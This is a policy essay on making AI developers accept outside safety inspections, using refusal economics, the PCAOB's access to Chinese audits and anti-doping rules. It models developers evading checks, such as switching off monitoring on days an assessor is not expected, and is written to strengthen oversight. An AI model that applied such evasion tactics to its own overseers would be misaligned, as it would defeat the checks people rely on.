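Ronald Dye's *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985) identifies another gap. Outsiders often don't know whether a silent company has any proof to offer. If half the sellers in the example have none, the silent group includes many average and good products, and buyers should estimate the group's average quality at about 2.6. A seller who could prove a 2 then does better by staying silent. Similarly, an AI developer may never have run the test an assessor asks about, or a contract with a customer may forbid it to share the results.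 A developer with bad results can pretend to be in either situation.

People may also fail to draw the right conclusion from silence. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested this with a game. One player saw a secret number from 1 to 5 and could reveal it truthfully or stay silent. The other player guessed the number and earned more for an accurate guess, while the first earned more for a high guess. Players revealed high numbers and withheld low ones. Many guessers were not suspicious enough of silence unless they received repeated feedback. On average, the players who withheld numbers had correctly predicted the guesses. The public gets little such feedback about AI developers because it rarely learns what was in the documents they refused to show.

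### How much a refusal changes the odds

Suppose 20 of 100 developers are hiding a serious problem, and 16 of those 20 refuse an inspection. Of the 80 with no such problem, 24 also refuse because they fear exposing their trade secrets. Of the 40 developers that refuse, 16 are hiding a problem, so a refusal raises the estimated chance of a problem from 20 to 40 per cent.

Now suppose the inspectors offer better protection for secrets, and only 4 of the 80 honest developers still refuse. If the other 16 refuse as before, a refusal means an 80 per cent chance of a problem. The general rule is:

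odds after a refusal = odds before × (share of developers with a problem who refuse / share of the others who refuse)

The prior odds are 20 to 80, or 1 to 4. Multiplying them by 80/30 gives odds of 2 to 3, a probability of 40 per cent. Multiplying them by 80/5 instead gives odds of 4 to 1, a probability of 80 per cent.

Methods that protect secrets, such as managed access or technical proofs, therefore both reassure honest developers and make the remaining refusals more suspicious. Dishonest developers may notice this and start to accept inspections. If only 4 of the 20 still refused, a refusal would mean a 50 per cent chance of a problem, but inspectors would have access to the other 16.

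Assessors learn nothing from a refusal that every developer would make, whether or not it had something to hide. Anthropic's decision to keep its model architecture from METR is probably close to such a refusal, since most of its rivals would want to do the same. It is more suspicious when a developer withholds power readings that its competitors hand over. Outsiders can make that comparison only if assessors send every developer the same basic list of requests.

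Even if 80 per cent of developers that refuse a check have something to hide, one in five does not. A refusal therefore justifies a closer look but does not prove wrongdoing, as the search for Iraq's non-existent weapons stockpiles showed.

### When refusing is cheaper than being inspected

A developer that considers only money will refuse if:

e × F < s + (d − u) × L

F is the fine for refusing, and e is the chance that the regulator imposes it. The inspection itself costs s, which includes staff time and the risk of leaks. The developer would lose L if a hidden problem became known. Inspectors would find the problem with probability d, and after a refusal it would become known with probability u, perhaps through a whistleblower.

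A developer with a turnover of €20 billion would lose €600 million by refusing an inspection if the fine were 3 per cent of turnover and the regulator were certain to impose it. If the inspection would cost the developer €100 million and it had nothing to hide, it would save €500 million by letting the inspectors in.

Now suppose the developer is hiding a problem that would keep its main model off the market for three months and cost it €5 billion. If inspectors have a 50 per cent chance of finding the problem, and it has a 10 per cent chance of coming out even if the developer refuses, the right-hand side is €100 million plus 40 per cent of €5 billion, or €2.1 billion. The developer is better off refusing and paying the fine. The same is true whenever inspectors have more than a 20 per cent chance of finding the problem.

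A fine of this size gets inspectors into the companies with the least to hide. It still has some value, because the companies that refuse anyway look more suspicious. But if enforcement is so weak that the developer sees only a 10 per cent chance of having to pay, the expected fine is €60 million, less than the cost of an inspection, and the honest developer refuses as well.

The legislator could raise the fine above €2.1 billion, or 10.5 per cent of turnover. It could also make the developer suspend sales until the inspection takes place, so that a long refusal would cost at least as much as discovery. A gentler option is to reduce the loss from discovery for developers that cooperate. If the developer could keep selling its model while it fixed the problem under supervision, at a cost of €1 billion, the right-hand side would fall to €500 million. The developer would then let the inspectors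 in to avoid the €600 million fine.

These figures are invented, and managers care about more than money. A founder who believes the company is in a decisive race may accept a very large fine to avoid losing three months.

### American inspections of Chinese audits

The United States has used access to its stock exchanges to overcome another government's refusal. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects the accounting firms that audit companies listed in the United States. It works in more than 50 jurisdictions, but China kept it out for more than a decade, according to the law firm Orrick (2022).

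Under the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act of 2020, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) would ban trading in companies that used uninspected auditors if the PCAOB found for three years in a row that a government was obstructing its inspections. More than 200 Chinese companies were affected, according to a letter published by the Office of Senator Rick Scott (2025).

The PCAOB made its first such finding in 2021. The following April, China's securities regulator began to help with its requests for documents, and in August 2022 the two sides signed an agreement. The PCAOB's *FACT SHEET* (2022) lists three conditions for complete access:

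- The PCAOB alone would choose which firms, audits and possible violations to examine.
- It would see complete audit papers and could keep what it needed.
- It could interview, and take testimony from, anyone involved in the audits.

OpenAI's outside assessors have none of these rights in full. The PCAOB also tested whether China would keep its promise. It deliberately chose the kinds of audit that China had previously refused to open, including audits of large state-owned companies. More than 30 staff spent nine weeks in Hong Kong examining eight audits by two firms, KPMG Huazhen and PwC's Hong Kong firm. They added one of the eight after a firm disclosed new information on the first day of fieldwork. They asked for documents in two batches, one halfway through and one at the end, so they would have noticed a failure to deliver while they could still react.

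The PCAOB reported that the Chinese authorities had withheld and redacted nothing, and it withdrew its 2021 finding on 15 December 2022. In inspection reports published the following May, it identified serious deficiencies in seven of the eight audits.

Erica Williams, then the PCAOB's chair, said the access was "only possible because of the leverage Congress created" (PCAOB, 2022). She had reason to present the agreement as a success, and China also had economic reasons to keep its companies on American exchanges. But the timing supports her claim, because China granted access in the second year of a three-year countdown, after more than a decade in which the PCAOB had no comparable threat.

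It is less clear whether the access has lasted. Congress shortened the countdown to two years at the end of 2022. In July 2025 the PCAOB revoked the registration of a Hong Kong accounting firm over its audit work for Luckin Coffee and two other companies, as Bloomberg Tax's *US Audit Board Chair Presses China Inspection Access on Last Day* (2025) reports. The same month, Senator Rick Scott and Representative John Moolenaar complained that the agreement lets the Chinese government control access to auditors and withhold some kinds of information.

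Their complaint is about what the agreement permits, so it does not contradict the PCAOB's account of what happened in 2022. Chinese officials had facilitated the interviews and arranged for witnesses to appear, so they could have become less helpful later without openly ending the arrangement. In February 2026, SEC chair Paul Atkins told senators that new PCAOB members would examine whether access was "robust", according to Bloomberg Tax's *Chinese Auditor Oversight Set for Renewed Scrutiny Under Atkins* (2026). *US SEC’s Atkins says PCAOB members to review China compliance* (Roland, 2026) describes suspicions that China may be gaming the agreement.

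An AI version of this system would need to test access regularly and use a much shorter countdown, because a developer that refused an inspection could replace the model in question several times in two years. The 60-day deadlines in the American rules on blocked export checks suit AI better.

### Refusing a drug test

Sport has a simpler rule. The new edition of the World Anti-Doping Agency's rules, the *2027 World Anti-Doping Code* (2026), makes it a violation to refuse a test "without compelling justification". The normal ban is four years, as it is for steroids and other serious substances. The agency's *Redline 2021 World Anti-Doping Code and 2027 World Anti-Doping Code*, which marks the changes from the previous edition, shows no change to the rule on refusals.

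If refusing a drug test brings the same four-year ban as failing it, a guilty athlete has no reason to refuse. When the test has a 60 per cent chance of detecting a steroid, a doped athlete faces an expected ban of 2.4 years by taking it and four years by refusing. Taking the test is better even if detection is almost certain. A fine of 3 per cent of turnover for refusing an inspection does not have this effect, because the developer may be hiding something that would cost it far more.

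Several other rules make refusal harder. Athletes accept the Code as a condition of taking part in sport, so testers do not have to negotiate each visit. Athletes in the main testing pool have to report their whereabouts, and testers can arrive without notice. Three missed tests or failures to report within 12 months normally bring a two-year ban, so athletes cannot escape punishment by never being at home. Retirement does not end a case about earlier conduct.

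The Code also limits the automatic four-year ban to a narrow, well-defined act. Declining to help with an investigation does not count as tampering, although a sport's own rules may punish it. Athletes have a right to a fair hearing, and a panel can reduce the ban to two years if an athlete unintentionally failed to give a sample.

AI rules could require a developer that disputes a request for records to seal them and deposit them with a neutral party, who would open them only if the developer lost. Arbitrators described a similar approach in a doping case against the Chinese swimmer Sun Yang. In 2018 he challenged the credentials of the people who had come to test him, and someone with him broke the container that held his blood sample. In its first ruling, the Court of Arbitration for Sport said that he could have handed over the samples and argued about the credentials afterwards. A Swiss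 court set that ruling aside over an arbitrator's apparent bias, but the arbitration court later banned him for four years and three months.

Drug testing in sport is an imperfect comparison because an athlete either gives a urine sample or doesn't, while developers usually refuse only part of a request, often for a plausible reason such as protecting trade secrets. A four-year ban for every disagreement about scope would be too harsh, so the heavy penalty should apply only to clear acts, such as barring an inspector from a declared site or failing to preserve a named log.

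### Clauses that weaken the veto

Rules can also limit how many refusals are possible. The table lists six clauses, with the refusals each one addresses and its main risk.

| Clause | Refusal it addresses | Main risk | Closest existing example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consent given in advance | Entry, interviews, continuation | The terms go out of date before the check | Anti-doping rules |
| Assessors assigned by a third party | Choice of assessor | The assessor lacks the right expertise | Pollution audits in the Gujarat experiment |
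| Unannounced visits | Delay while the host prepares | Disruption, and less time to vet visitors | Drug tests outside competitions |
| Neutral judge of redactions | Publication | Slow rulings | Official review in the FRONTIER Act bill |
| Unredacted copy for a regulator | Publication | Leaks or political misuse | Verifiers' reports under the same bill |
| Published refusals | Any, by making it visible | Readers misjudge a reasonable refusal | Transluce's promised list of declined requests |

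Legislators should ask for consent when the developer wants something in return, such as a licence, a stock listing or a supply of chips. Brundage and colleagues suggest that governments include audits in their purchasing requirements, especially for AI used in health and defence. The developer would then agree to entry, private interviews and a minimum period of access before anyone knew what an assessor might find. The contract also needs a way to add requests, because nobody can list every useful document years ahead. A developer could otherwise avoid questions by terminating the contract, so assessors should be able to examine events from the contract period after it ends, much as anti-doping officials can pursue a retired athlete.

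A body that assigns assessors needs a list of qualified candidates. Brundage and colleagues propose an accreditation programme and a body modelled on the PCAOB that would audit the auditors, and this body could also keep the list. The developer should be able to object to a candidate with a real conflict of interest, but if it could reject candidates without giving a reason, it would soon be choosing its own assessor again. Suppose two of six assessors are strict and the body draws one at random. The chance of drawing a strict one is 33 per cent. It falls to 20 per cent if the developer can first reject one of the strict assessors, and to zero if it can reject both.

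The field has so few assessors that a random draw could easily send a cybersecurity specialist to examine biological risks. The body would have to draw separately within each specialty, and some specialties may have only two or three candidates.

Unannounced visits help most with conduct that a developer can quickly stop or conceal. Suppose a developer turns off part of its monitoring on one day in ten to speed up its research. With a week's notice of each visit, it will have the monitoring on when the assessor arrives. Twelve unannounced visits a year on random days would have a 72 per cent chance of catching it at least once. An assessor can do some of these checks remotely by demanding the current day's logs within an hour. Developers will reasonably want to vet visitors, but they can do that when the contract begins, without knowing the dates.

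A neutral judge would read the disputed passage and decide whether the contract allows the developer to remove it. METR can publicly dispute Anthropic's redactions, but it cannot get anyone to overrule them. Anthropic's Sam McCandlish cited both commercial secrecy and the risk of speeding up rivals as reasons for redacting METR's report on acceleration. A judge could uphold only the second reason, or order a summary that leaves out the method. The judge would have to rule quickly, perhaps within two weeks. Until then, the assessor could publish everything else and note the dispute, so that the developer would gain nothing by delaying.

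A regulator that receives the full report can act on evidence redacted from other versions. Brundage and colleagues suggest giving unredacted reports to a company's board and executives and, in some cases, to regulators. A regulator with too few experts may file the report without acting on it, so the law should require the regulator to respond in writing by a fixed date. The developer may worry more that the government wants the technology for its own military, or that officials will punish companies they dislike. The law could allow only named officials to see the report and let them use it only for safety purposes, but a developer that distrusts its government will doubt that those limits would hold.

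Publishing refusals takes the least effort of the six. The experiment by Jin and colleagues suggests that readers give too little weight to silence, so leaving a blank space in a report is not enough. A VoxEU column on voluntary disclosure advises policymakers to help customers understand what silence means. Beside each conclusion, an assessor could state what it requested, what reason the developer gave for refusing, and how confident the assessor would have been with the missing evidence. Over time, a common format would also show how often developers refuse each kind of request, which readers need to know to judge a particular refusal. Assessors might make needless requests to embarrass a developer, but a standard list of requests would limit that too.

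These clauses depend on one another. A regulator gains little from an unredacted report if the developer chose a lenient assessor and kept the important records out of scope.

### Continuing without the evidence

Even with all these clauses, some developers will withhold something. The rules can specify what an inspector should assume when that happens. Similarly, when a foreign exporter withholds its records from an investigation into unfairly low prices, American trade officials can calculate the import duty from other evidence and choose figures that are unfavourable to the exporter.

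A limit on training compute could work similarly. In the earlier example of a developer with 50,000 chips, the declared uses left enough computing unexplained for a run above the limit. The rule could treat that computing as one large training run, with all the duties that apply to such a run, unless the developer showed otherwise. If the chips had been idle, the developer would then have a strong reason to get the power readings from the data-centre operator.

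This approach does not require anyone to prove bad faith. But the assumption has to allow for errors in estimating how heavily the chips were used, or an honest developer's idle time could count as a violation.

The regulator could treat any safety claim that the developer won't let anyone check as unproven. For example, a developer that refused to let an assessor test its monitoring could no longer cite that monitoring as a reason to release a risky model. It might have to add another safeguard or limit the model's use. The regulator would still reach a decision, although it would not know whether the monitoring worked.

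### The risk of leaks

Suppose each outsider who sees a developer's secrets has a 1 per cent chance of leaking something important in a year. The chance of at least one leak is then about 6 per cent with six outsiders and about 15 per cent with 16. A second assessor, a judge and a team of officials could easily account for the extra ten people.

Hurel and colleagues found that poorly understood security risks lead developers to restrict access, which leaves assessors without the information they need. Their study excluded access by government regulators, so it does not cover the risks of sending regulators an unredacted report. *Third-Party Compliance Reviews for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* also lists security, cost, and damage to the company's reputation as drawbacks of outside reviews, but concludes that practices from other industries can partly mitigate all three.

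Companies already accept some of this risk. Brundage and colleagues point out that companies routinely show sensitive information to financial auditors, potential buyers and security testers. The risk is greatest for information a rival could use immediately, such as a training method, and for details of weaknesses an attacker could exploit. The rules could let the judge and the regulator read this material on the developer's premises without taking a copy.

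Publishing a developer's refusal to share a file seldom reveals what the file contains, so the risk of leaks is a poor reason to keep refusals secret. It is also a weak reason to oppose assigned assessors, who would see the same material as the ones the developer now chooses.

### Whether people would speak less freely

Engineers may stop writing down their doubts if a regulator will read them, and a developer might investigate fewer of its own failures. The public would then have stronger rights to see the developer's records, but those records would contain less useful information.

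Since 1976, American pilots have been able to report mistakes confidentially to NASA, which removes the names before sharing the lessons. The aviation regulator generally does not fine or suspend a pilot for an unintentional violation that the pilot reported within ten days, unless it involved a crime or an accident. The PCAOB also gives accounting firms a year to correct weaknesses in their quality control before making those weaknesses public. Anti-doping rules can halve the ban of an athlete who confesses before anyone suspects a violation.

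An AI law could similarly promise lighter treatment for problems that a developer reports and fixes, and keep the heavy penalties for refusal, concealment and lies. Lighter treatment reduces L in the earlier calculation, so it also makes developers more willing to let inspectors in. The promise would also have to cover individual employees. The Anti-Doping Code bans people from sport for at least two years if they retaliate against someone who reports a violation in good faith. An AI law could forbid developers from punishing staff for answering an assessor's questions.

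Staff would probably still be somewhat less candid if every conversation might reach a government. The rules could keep informal discussions out of the regulator's copy unless the assessor relied on them for a finding.

### Whether developers would move

A developer could avoid strict rules by moving its training to another country. Some Chinese companies did something similar in August 2022. Two weeks before the PCAOB signed its agreement with China, five large state-owned companies, including PetroChina and China Life, announced they would leave the New York Stock Exchange. They did not publicly cite the inspections as the reason, but they were among the companies whose audits China considered most sensitive. A rule that threatens exclusion therefore loses some of the companies inspectors most want to examine.

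Leaving a jurisdiction helps a developer less if the penalty still applies elsewhere. A doping ban automatically applies in every sport in every country that follows the Code, so an athlete cannot escape it by changing federation. No such agreement exists for AI, but one large market can partly achieve the same effect if its rules apply to every model sold there, wherever the developer trained it. A developer that earns a quarter of its revenue in the EU would have to give up that revenue to escape EU rules.

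A developer could also withdraw only some of its products. In 2024 Meta, citing unpredictable regulation, withheld its new models that handle images and text from release in the EU but continued to sell advertising there. Moving the whole company would be much harder, because a developer needs huge supplies of chips and electricity and staff willing to move. The United States controls exports of the best chips, so it could require the buyer to accept inspections in the new country too.

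A law tied to sales has the least effect on models that a developer keeps for internal use, because the developer can withhold them from a strict market without losing customers. To cover these models, legislators would have to attach the duty to the company, its chips or the place where its staff work. The staff's location is the easiest of the three for the company to change.
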